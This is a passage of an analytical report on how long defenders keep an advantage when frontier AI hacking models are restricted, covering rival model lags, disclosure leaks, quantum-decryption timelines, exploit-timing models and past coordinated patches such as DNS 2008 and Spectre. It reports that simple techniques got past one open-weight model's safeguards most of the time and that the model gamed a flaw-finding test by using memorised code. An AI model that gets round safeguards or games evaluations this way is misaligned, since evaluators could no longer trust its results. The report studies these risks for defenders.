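Both studies describe people searching before modern AI. AI could raise rediscovery rates, because many searchers now use the same few models on the same popular code. The evidence for this is still indirect. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws as Mythos without using it, and that the security firm Aisle claimed its own AI system did better in several tests. By mid-August, the Chinese company Z.ai claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the kernel, or core, of Linux, an operating system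 that Anthropic's partners were also searching. But calculating a rediscovery rate requires knowing how many flaws appear on both companies' lists, and the totals alone don't show that.

### Leaks from the trusted circle

Every month, the Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security firms details of flaws before Microsoft releases the fixes, so that the firms can prepare to detect attacks. This is a small example of giving defenders access first.

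In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft notified members of the programme on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. It later dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July, the day before it released the fixes. The fixes were incomplete, and by late July attackers had broken into more than 400 systems. Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups based in China.

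Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, concluded from the timing that somebody had leaked the details. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the leak came from its programme. Nobody has publicly proved that there was a leak, and Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable pointed out that attackers could have found the flaws themselves, perhaps with help from an AI model. The contest had also shown everyone that such an attack was possible. In August Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government.

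If the programme did leak, the warning helped attackers more than it helped most SharePoint users, who had no fix to install yet. A developer who admits more members gets more software repaired but also raises the risk of a leak. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking during a delay (an invented figure), a group of ten would have about a 10% chance of a leak, and a group of fifty, roughly the size of Anthropic's programme at its launch, would have about a 40% chance.

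Restricted AI models can leak too. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's outside vendors, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Such access is easier to reverse than a leaked flaw, because the developer can close the account. Nobody could reverse a theft of the model's weights, but none is publicly known for Mythos Preview.

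A rival can also copy a model's capabilities gradually by training its own model on enough of the original's answers, which is called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) mentions an unproven suggestion that Z.ai did this with American models to build GLM-5.2, which it released in June. Restricting a model to about fifty organisations makes it harder to distil, but rivals can still distil the developer's public models.

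### How far rivals lag behind

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a weak cipher. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually need an expert with at least ten years' experience.

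AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack on their own. The test used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs. AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

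The range is a little too precise. In the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks, and a model may stall on a network because it cannot sustain a long plan rather than because it cannot hack. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

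A more important limitation is that all the matching closed models came out before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the jump of April 2026, and the next one, Kimi K3, did not. Its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 did complete "The Last Ones" once in ten runs.

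### When the Mythos head start ended

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. The company gave selected security partners access first, held the weights back for two weeks of safety work, and published them on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai improved it partly by having it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, had argued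 in June that China lacked the advanced chips and data for a competitive frontier model. A chip shortage may well slow the training of new base models, but it did not prevent Z.ai from greatly improving one skill by training an existing base model further.

Anthropic concluded that the head start was over. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (14%). The difference of about 1.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points, so the results can't distinguish the two models, but they are also compatible with a lead of up to six points for Mythos Preview. The uncertainty is larger if the attempts were repeated tries at the same flaws.

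Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it sells closed models, and its case for restricting access is stronger if an open-weight rival is dangerous. In the same tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on, a result that also helps Anthropic promote its models. But Anthropic conceded that a free model had nearly caught up with one it was holding back, which does not obviously help its business.

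The US government's assessment suggests a similar date. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cybersecurity and put it around four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before the end of August is late April, shortly after Mythos Preview was announced.

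By the research group Epoch AI's measure, however, the head start had not ended in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That was in January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early October and early November, giving a head start of roughly 180 to 215 days.

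The best single figure for the head start is therefore 143 days, if GLM-5.3 is accepted as an equal. That is shorter than the six to 18 months that Logan Graham of Anthropic guessed in April, and 25 days shorter than the 24-week window that did best in Landolt and colleagues' two-flaw game.

### What counts as an equal model

Other tests of GLM-5.3 show why the estimates differ. Z.ai published its own scores, and the security firm Irregular tested the model on simulated attacks that require many dependent steps.

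| Who tested GLM-5.3 | What the test measures | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Working exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |
| Z.ai | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5 | 83.8 (Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai | Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4 | 78.0 (Mythos 5) |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, similar but not identical tests) |

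GLM-5.3 matched the newest restricted model at finding flaws but was well behind it at exploiting them. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai conceded this weakness. Exploitation matters more for a delay, because Mythos Preview was held back over its jump in that skill.

Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview, so a model can trail Mythos 5 and still match Mythos Preview, the model from April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives Mythos Preview a score of 57.2 on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4 that Z.ai claims for GLM-5.3. This only loosely supports Anthropic's conclusion, because CAISI and Z.ai ran the benchmark separately. Even government testers got 21.4 for GLM-5.2 in one assessment and 24 in another, so a three-point gap between two testers means little.

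Scores for finding flaws can also mislead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by noticing what has changed. This doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original, which are the kind defenders and attackers look for. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it is unclear whether remembering code inflates GLM-5.3's scores more than those of its rivals.

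To estimate a single lag in months, testers have to combine many results into one score. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance would have about a 91% chance if it were 400 points stronger. A single score works well if one model is better than another at everything, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview 70.5 to 65.6 on CAISI's set of hacking puzzles and lost 40.7 to 57.2 on ExploitBench. Which model is ahead overall depends on how many tests of each kind go into the score, and that choice can change the estimated lag by months.

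The release of GPT-5.5 also shows that a head start can continue after a second model matches the first. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. But GPT-5.5 was closed, so an attacker who could get round OpenAI's controls had a similar tool within weeks of 7 April, while other attackers had to wait for open weights.

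Small differences in success rates matter less to an attacker who can try again. If attempts were independent, GLM-5.3 would produce at least one working exploit in 20 attempts about 93% of the time, and Mythos Preview about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, because there are some flaws a model fails to exploit every time, but repeated attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full run through its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the Claude models they matched.

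Attackers may not need a model as capable as Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that most criminal groups gain more from a moderately skilled assistant that helps with every stage of an attack and runs privately, without a developer watching, because no single task such as writing exploits holds them back. On this view, the important date was 16 June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, only 70 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The argument is plausible for gangs that use known methods against poorly defended companies. It applies less to attacks on well-maintained browsers and operating systems, where new exploits are scarce and Mythos Preview's advantage was largest.

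The 143-day figure also leaves out anyone who had such a model before the public did. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 by 14 August at the latest, and its selected partners got access while the weights were still private. A state with its own AI programme could have secretly built something similar, just as a state could have secretly rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in the 1980s.

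## What do attackers do while they wait?

While attackers wait for a capability, they can collect material it will unlock, use weapons they expect to lose, and study the defenders' repairs. If somebody has announced the capability, attackers can also start building their own version. Only some of this work is wasted once defenders finish theirs.

### Recording secrets to read later

Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and read it once a large quantum computer exists. Most secure connections on the internet use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. The common methods rely on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve in any useful time but a large quantum computer could. Nobody is known to have such a machine. In a press release of 2 December, the NSA (2026) warned that adversaries are already recording traffic to read later.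 Outsiders can rarely check this, because copying traffic leaves the original untouched.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems holding long-term secrets therefore need to change their encryption well before the machine arrives. A rule now known as Mosca's inequality makes this precise. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the move to new encryption will take, and z the number of years until the machine arrives. Attackers will be able to read some of the data too early if

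x + y > z

The last message under the old encryption goes out y years from now and must stay secret for x years after that.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for ten years, it needs nine years from 2026 to change its encryption, and the machine arrives in 2040. The secrecy period and the encryption change add up to 19 years, five more than the 14 years until the machine arrives. A record sent in 2035 should stay secret until 2045, but attackers can read it in 2040. If the hospital changes its encryption in four years instead, the total is 14 years, and the last vulnerable record stops being sensitive just as the machine arrives.

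The nine and four years match the US government's old and new deadlines for the change. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order this year moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030. The table shows what the 2030 deadline would achieve for secrets that must be kept for ten years, depending on when the machine arrives.

| Quantum computer arrives in | Traffic readable too early, 2035 deadline | Traffic readable too early, 2030 deadline |
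|---|---|---|
| 2035 | Sent 2025 to 2035 | Sent 2025 to 2030 |
| 2040 | Sent 2030 to 2035 | None |
| 2045 | None | None |

If a quantum computer that can break today's encryption arrives in 2035, attackers will be able to read some secrets they have already recorded, because new encryption protects only what people send after they adopt it. A delay can still help by giving those secrets time to expire. If the computer arrives in 2040 instead, every ten-year secret sent between 2025 and 2030 will have expired, even though attackers will have had five more years to record traffic. The delay does much less to protect a spy's identity, which may have to stay secret for 50 years.

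The move to quantum-resistant algorithms has begun. New equipment for US national security systems must use them from 1 January 2027, and Google has set 2029 as its own target. But some equipment can't be switched over by a software update. According to the NSA, the part of a device that checks whether its built-in software is genuine may depend on one algorithm for the device's whole life. If an organisation buys a device now and that check isn't quantum-resistant, it may have to replace the hardware later.

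The new algorithms can fail too. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that its researchers found using Mythos Preview, after 60 hours of work and about $100,000 in usage costs. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day. No production system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it.

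Recording is also less useful against signatures than against encryption. An attacker who breaks a signature scheme in 2040 can forge signatures from then on, but gains little from having recorded genuine ones in 2026. In Mosca's terms, x is close to zero, so users mainly need to replace the scheme before a quantum computer can break it.

A break in an encryption standard that people already use would be worse, since attackers may hold years of traffic encrypted with it. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM (for agreeing on keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures), two standards at the centre of the American migration. It had sent the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a newly formed group of independent cryptographers, estimates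 that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. Earlier attacks take vastly fewer operations and are still far from practical.

The group expects the attack to improve but advises against waiting for better standards, because waiting would prolong the use of systems that a quantum computer could break much more easily. It also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. An attacker who records hybrid traffic has to break every scheme to read it.

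More discoveries may follow. The NSA's December warning also mentioned private disclosures by AI companies about cryptographic systems in current use. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms, and didn't say whether the disclosures went beyond what was already public. The warning gives users a reason to hurry without showing attackers where to look, but users also can't tell from it which of their systems to replace first.

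### Attacking before the fix arrives

Attackers can keep recorded traffic for later, but an unused exploit may stop working at any time. An attacker who expects to lose an exploit soon has a reason to use it now.

In January 2021, researchers at the Taiwanese firm DEVCORE reported serious flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server that many organisations host themselves. Attackers were already using the flaws quietly against chosen targets, and Microsoft attributed the attacks to a group based in China. Microsoft planned to release fixes on 9 March. In the last days of February, the attacks spread to servers around the world, and several other hacking groups joined in. Microsoft brought the release forward to 2 March. More groups then started attacking servers without the fixes, and tens of thousands of organisations were eventually breached.

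Microsoft investigated whether the details had leaked from its programme for warning security firms, which also came under suspicion in the SharePoint case four years later. A leak would explain how the other groups got the exploit and why they hurried. But the groups might also have shared the exploit among themselves or found the flaws separately, so the timing doesn't prove they knew a fix was coming.

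The rush had lasting effects because many attackers left back doors, which kept working after server owners installed the fix. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove hundreds of the back doors from American servers.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models the choice between using an exploit now and saving it. An exploit's persistence is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it, and its stealth is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does. The attacker knows how much is at stake today but not how much will be at stake in later years, so the best policy is to use the exploit only when the stakes reach a certain threshold.

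Let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w the value today of one unit of gain next year. The value V of holding the exploit is then

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first term covers the years in which the attacker uses the exploit, gains G, and may be able to use it again. The second covers the years in which the attacker saves it. Solving for V gives

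V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

In the main example, a roll of a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. A gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today, and using the exploit halves its chance of surviving. The table gives the best threshold and the attacker's expected gain in the first year for several levels of persistence.

| Persistence | Best threshold | Chance of use in a given year | Expected gain in the first year | Value of the exploit |
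|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 50% | 2.5 | 7.69 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 67% | 3.0 | 5.77 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 83% | 3.3 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 3.66 |

Suppose that defenders get a new flaw-finding tool and the persistence of an attacker's exploit falls from 1.0 to 0.1. The attacker now uses the exploit at the first opportunity. The expected gain in the first year rises by 40%, but the exploit's total value falls by more than half. If the attacker's gains are the defenders' losses, defenders are better off overall, but more of the damage comes early, when many are least ready for it. So a surge of attacks after a defender-first release would not show that the release had failed.

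Ordinary rediscovery gives attackers little reason to hurry. The 2017 studies of software flaws estimated its rate at about 6% to 20% a year, so persistence would be between 0.94 and 0.8 if rediscovery were the only threat to the exploit. The best threshold in the example is 3 at both ends of that range. An attacker who knows a patch is coming next week has more reason to hurry, because the patch brings persistence close to zero on every system that will install it promptly.

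Criminals and states should also react differently. A gang that sells stolen card numbers faces much the same stakes every month, so its best policy is always to use an exploit at once and for as long as it works. A state may save an exploit for a war, so news that defenders are about to get a better tool should change its timing more than the gang's. Axelrod and Iliev similarly predicted that as the market for zero-day exploits grows and more people search for flaws, an unused exploit becomes less likely to keep working, so holders use theirs sooner.

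The evidence for the model is thin. Axelrod and Iliev apply it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet depended on four zero-days, any of which somebody might have found, so its makers had good reason not to wait. But the figures for Stuxnet's persistence and stealth are estimates made afterwards from the same events the model is supposed to explain. Axelrod and Iliev also conclude that China acted too early when it halted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. Real attackers may be impatient or face pressures that the model leaves out.

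### Learning from the repairs

When defenders use a head start to fix flaws, attackers can study the fixes. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so anyone can see its fixes before most users receive them.

Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview caused a crash through the original flaw in 14 cases and produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. The median fix was public for 19 days before the release that contained it, which is fast by the industry's standards.

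The researchers then tried 21 flaws in the kernel of Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview again produced eight working exploits, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. SecurityWeek reports that producing all eight took 18 hours. A large organisation that uses Microsoft's automatic patching service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of its machines, and forces a restart only on day 11.

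Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash with 13 of those and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had put in the lowest category. Administrators use such ratings to decide which patches can wait, but the ratings are based on the assumption that the attacker is human.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a similar experiment by Epoch AI, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 broke into all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The model used only what was public when each version came out, and Z.ai's safeguards never interfered. The attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user just visited a web page.

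| Target | Model | Successes | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | Mythos Preview | 8 of 18 fixes | About 12 hours for all eight | – |
| Windows kernel | Mythos Preview | 8 of 21 fixes | 18 hours for all eight | About $2,000 each |
| Full Firefox browser | GLM-5.3 | 6 of 6 versions | 12 to 48 hours each | About $1,000 each |
| Chrome browser | GLM-5.3 | None | – | About $100,000 in total |

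GLM-5.3's perfect score doesn't show that it is a better attacker than Mythos Preview, because the scores measure different things. Xiao and colleagues counted successes by individual fix, while Ament and colleagues counted them by browser version, and an attacker can choose the most useful of the fixes a version is missing. At a success rate of 8 in 18 per fix, an attacker with five independent fixes to choose from would have about a 95% chance of exploiting at least one.

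The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack after everything is set up. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic copy of the browser's environment to practise on. A criminal starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000, though perhaps less than a research group still working out whether the attack was possible.

Published fixes did not always give attackers enough to build a working attack. Xiao and colleagues tested the JavaScript engine alone, without the full browser's other protections. Against the newest complete versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 needed a second, unpublished flaw. Part of Epoch AI's result therefore comes from the model's skill at finding new flaws, and a shorter patch gap would not have removed that part. The model failed against Chrome. Ament and colleagues don't take much comfort from this, because better instructions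 or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, it shows that the same model and a similar budget can give very different results against two products of the same type.

An attacker's speed now matters less than the length of the patch gap. If a fix is public for 19 days before its release and an exploit takes two days to build, attackers have 17 days to use it before ordinary users can install the fix. Cutting the gap to a week would leave them five days. If attackers could then build the exploit in an hour, they would regain just under two days. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, so defenders have already shortened the gap somewhat. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is harder for open-source projects that review their code in public.

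These experiments also show how much a head start helps defenders. The best public Claude model in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, produced two Firefox exploits and no Windows exploits from the same fixes. While attackers had no better model, most of the fixes from Anthropic's programme gave them little help. That changed when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Attackers can now go back over every fix from the preceding months and look for machines that never installed it, so a flaw fixed in May is still useful to them in September.

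### Learning that it can be done

An announcement can help attackers even if it contains no technical details. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival laboratory could build a hacking model for $30 million and would gain $100 million if it worked. If the laboratory thinks the project has a 20% chance of success, the expected gain is $20 million, which is less than the cost, so it won't try. After hearing that somebody else has succeeded, it may raise its estimate to 80%. The expected gain is then $80 million, and the project is worth the money.

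Learning that a capability exists helps attackers more when they had doubted it was possible. In 2008, a researcher publicly guessed the details of a serious flaw in DNS, the internet's naming system, within two weeks of hearing that it existed. The flaw had been there for decades, but knowing that it existed, and roughly where, removed most of the work of finding it. AI laboratories had less to learn from such news in April 2026, because public tests already showed hacking skill rising with each new model.

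Z.ai is the obvious test case, since it trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks and published it less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But its models were getting better at these tasks before Z.ai had Mythos Preview to imitate. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that GLM-4.7 scored 23.5% on the flaw-finding test CyberGym and its successor, GLM-5, scored 43.2%. Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February, almost two months before the announcement, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*.

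The next two scores are 68.7% for GLM-5.1 and the 84.5% that Z.ai claims for GLM-5.3. Over the three steps, the odds of solving a task rose by factors of about 2.5, 2.9 and 2.5. If the announcement had set off a crash programme, the last step should be unusually large, but it isn't, even though it covers two releases. The comparison is rough because Z.ai submitted the earlier scores to the test's public leaderboard but had only announced the last one itself.

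On exploitation, by contrast, Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score after only two months and with the same base model. Such a jump suggests deliberate work on the skill that Anthropic had just described as dangerous. Z.ai presents the work as help for defenders, and Axios quotes the company as saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". That could be a reply to American companies that restrict their models, but it doesn't show when the work began or what prompted it.

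The lag between closed and open models is another clue. If the announcement had greatly sped up imitators, the lag should have shrunk, but the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 are within the range AISI had measured for the previous open-weight models. One of those, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, came out within weeks of the announcement, too soon to be a response to it, so the lag was already about that short. But Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance in exploitation, so rivals might have needed longer than usual to match it without extra effort.

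Z.ai trained for hacking skill after the announcement, but there is no good evidence that the announcement was the reason. The effect may have been a few weeks or nothing. Silence would also have hurt defenders. Anthropic could hardly have asked some fifty organisations to search their code urgently without telling them why, and everyone outside the programme would have had no warning to prepare.

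### When preparation cancels the defenders' gain

What matters is whether the attackers' preparations still work once the defence is in place.

| What attackers have prepared | What happens to it when defenders finish |
|---|---|
| An unused exploit | It stops working on every system that installs the fix |
| A back door | It works until somebody finds and removes it |
| Recorded traffic | It becomes readable if the old encryption falls, but its secrets lose value with age |
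| A hacking model of their own | It still works, with fewer flaws left to find |

A delay hurts attackers most when they have spent it collecting exploits, because fixes can make those exploits useless. Their stock can still grow if many systems never install the fixes, as in the earlier stockpile arithmetic. Fixes also don't remove back doors that attackers have already installed or protect traffic they have already recorded. If attackers can break in before a fix arrives and keep their access afterwards, a longer delay may give them more victims.

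Attackers can use a delay to become faster, but this adds little exposure if they were already fast. Suppose that both sides in the example at the start of this report use a delay to prepare. The attacker cuts exploit-building from five days to one, and the defenders cut installation from 30 days to ten, which brings their total from 50 days to 30. Exposure falls from 45 days to 29, even though the attacker has become five times faster and the defenders less than twice as fast. The attacker could never save more than five days, so the delay reduces exposure as long as the defenders can cut more than that from their 50.

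A single fix can also ruin many preparations. All of GLM-5.3's attacks on the newest versions of Firefox needed the same unpublished flaw as well as a recently published one. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. An attacker who had saved up a dozen exploits that depended on it could not have used any of them against an updated browser. But users whose passwords the attacker had already copied would still have had to change them.

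## What slows defenders who must act together?

An attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it alone, but defenders may need a researcher to report it, several vendors to write patches and thousands of operators to install them, often in a fixed order and in secret. Coordinating this work adds risk and takes time, which uses up part of any head start.

Whether adding parties is worth the extra risk of a leak depends on whether they can divide the work. Suppose that a repair takes 100 weeks of work in total, and that each party that knows of the flaw has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in any week (both figures are invented). Ten parties finish in ten weeks, with about an 18% chance of a leak. Fifty parties finish in two weeks with the same chance of a leak, because five times as many parties keep the secret for a fifth of the time. If n parties share W weeks of work and each has a weekly leak chance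 q, the chance that the secret holds is

(1 − q)^(n × W/n) = (1 − q)^W

so the number of parties cancels out.

When each maker has to repair its own product, adding makers raises the risk of a leak without shortening the work. Fifty makers who each need ten weeks still take ten weeks, and the chance of a leak rises to about 63%. Everyone also has to wait for the slowest maker. If each has an independent 90% chance of being ready on time, everyone in a group of ten will be ready about 35% of the time, and everyone in a group of 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

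### The DNS repair of 2008

DNS turns names such as google.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Early in 2008 Dan Kaminsky, of the security firm IOActive, accidentally found a flaw that let attackers redirect users to false sites. The flaw was in the design of DNS, so it appeared in the products of every vendor that had followed the design correctly, as Kaminsky explained in eWeek's *DNS Flaw Leaves Major Internet Security Hole*. A vendor that released its patch early would have alerted attackers to the flaw in every other vendor's products.

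ADTmag's *Massive Patch Coming for DNS Vulnerability* (2008) reports that 16 researchers met at Microsoft's campus in March and agreed that all the makers should release their patches together. CERT/CC contacted roughly 150 makers, first with a survey that gave no details and later with a technical description. Kaminsky had to reveal the flaw to the companies that had to fix it. Schneier suggests in *The DNS Vulnerability* that Microsoft and Cisco would have had no reason to believe the warning otherwise.

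The makers released their patches on 8 July, 99 days after the meeting, while the details were still secret. Some large internet providers, such as Comcast, had received the patch early and were already installing it. The patch also revealed little about the flaw, because it made the attack much harder instead of repairing the flaw directly. It raised the number of combinations an attacker had to guess from about 65,000 to about a billion.

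Kaminsky planned to publish the details on 6 August and asked other researchers not to speculate before then. Few people knew the details, but Prince (2008), in *DNS Protocol Flaw*, found "no shortage of opinions" within a week. On 21 July, the researcher Halvar Flake published a guess (Dark Reading, *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*). According to eWeek, the security firm Matasano, which knew the details, then confirmed the guess on its blog, apparently by accident. In a response reprinted by CircleID, Kaminsky urged people to patch that day, even if they had to stay late.

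The leak left operators 13 days instead of 29 to install the patch before the details became public. A leak in May would have been far worse, because nobody had a patch to install then. According to *DNS May Be Patched, but Danger Still Lurks* (Jackson, 2008), by 6 August Kaminsky reported wide uptake, including tests at 70% of the Fortune 500 companies. However, Kaminsky had organised the effort himself, and the figure covers only very large companies. Schneier thought the details had undoubtedly reached criminals before the leak because too many people knew them, but nobody could check this.

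Operators outside the circle lost little by being excluded, since nearly all of them got the patch on the same day. But they lacked a reason to hurry, because Kaminsky was asking administrators to make an urgent change to a critical system without telling them what was wrong with it.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 Google told Intel about serious flaws in its processors. The flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, affected almost every modern computer and could let an attacker read sensitive data. Flashpoint's *Understanding the Meltdown and Spectre Vulnerabilities* notes that software updates could fix Meltdown, but that Spectre would remain a problem for the foreseeable future. Chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies all had work to do, much of which depended on the others' work. TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* reports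 that people from Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, speaking at a conference in 2018, described choosing whom to tell as one of many challenges.

Accounts differ on when developers learned of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws. *Embargo/Foundation questions, Intel CPU/speculation bugs*, a post to a mailing list for users of BSD, a family of free operating systems, says that Amazon, Google and Linux had six months' notice. Another post, *Spectre & Meltdown*, says that the Linux, Windows and Mac developers heard only in early November. Both say that FreeBSD, one of the larger BSD projects, heard around Christmas. Smaller cloud companies and most other BSD projects learned of the flaws when the public did, on 3 January 2018. Tech Wire Asia's *Spectre & Meltdown highlight tech industry’s disparities* names DigitalOcean as one of the companies not told in advance.

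The Meltdown and Spectre flaws stayed secret for about seven months and became public roughly a week earlier than planned. MacSurfer's *Meltdown and Spectre* explains that the plan was to let companies develop fixes and cloud providers install them before publication. This partly worked, since the large companies told in advance had at least some kind of fix on the day the news broke, though there was no complete fix for Spectre.

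Exclusion did more harm than in the DNS case, because the outsiders had to start writing fixes when attackers could already read about the flaws. In Sherrill (2018), *Intel vulnerability discussion*, a member of the same BSD list points out that DragonFly BSD, which got no notice, had fixes within about 48 hours, and concludes that it could have had them almost six months sooner. But DragonFly's users were no worse off than anyone else during those six months, as long as attackers didn't know about the flaws. The harm came mainly in the two days after publication, and lasted longer for projects with no developer who could write a fix so quickly.

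Intel had a reason not to warn small projects early. DragonFly's developers could repair only their own system, so telling them would have added a possible leak without speeding up anyone else's repair. The suspected SharePoint leak of 2025 involved this kind of advance notice. But a coordinator that uses market share to decide whom to warn will leave out the same users every time. Sherrill responded that BSD might be 1% of the market, but the flaws affected almost all of its users.

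Commercial ties also affected who was told about the flaws early. A post to a FreeBSD mailing list, *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese hardware companies heard about them before the US government did. That order made more sense as a way to get products fixed, since the hardware companies had patches to prepare, than as a way to protect the most important systems.

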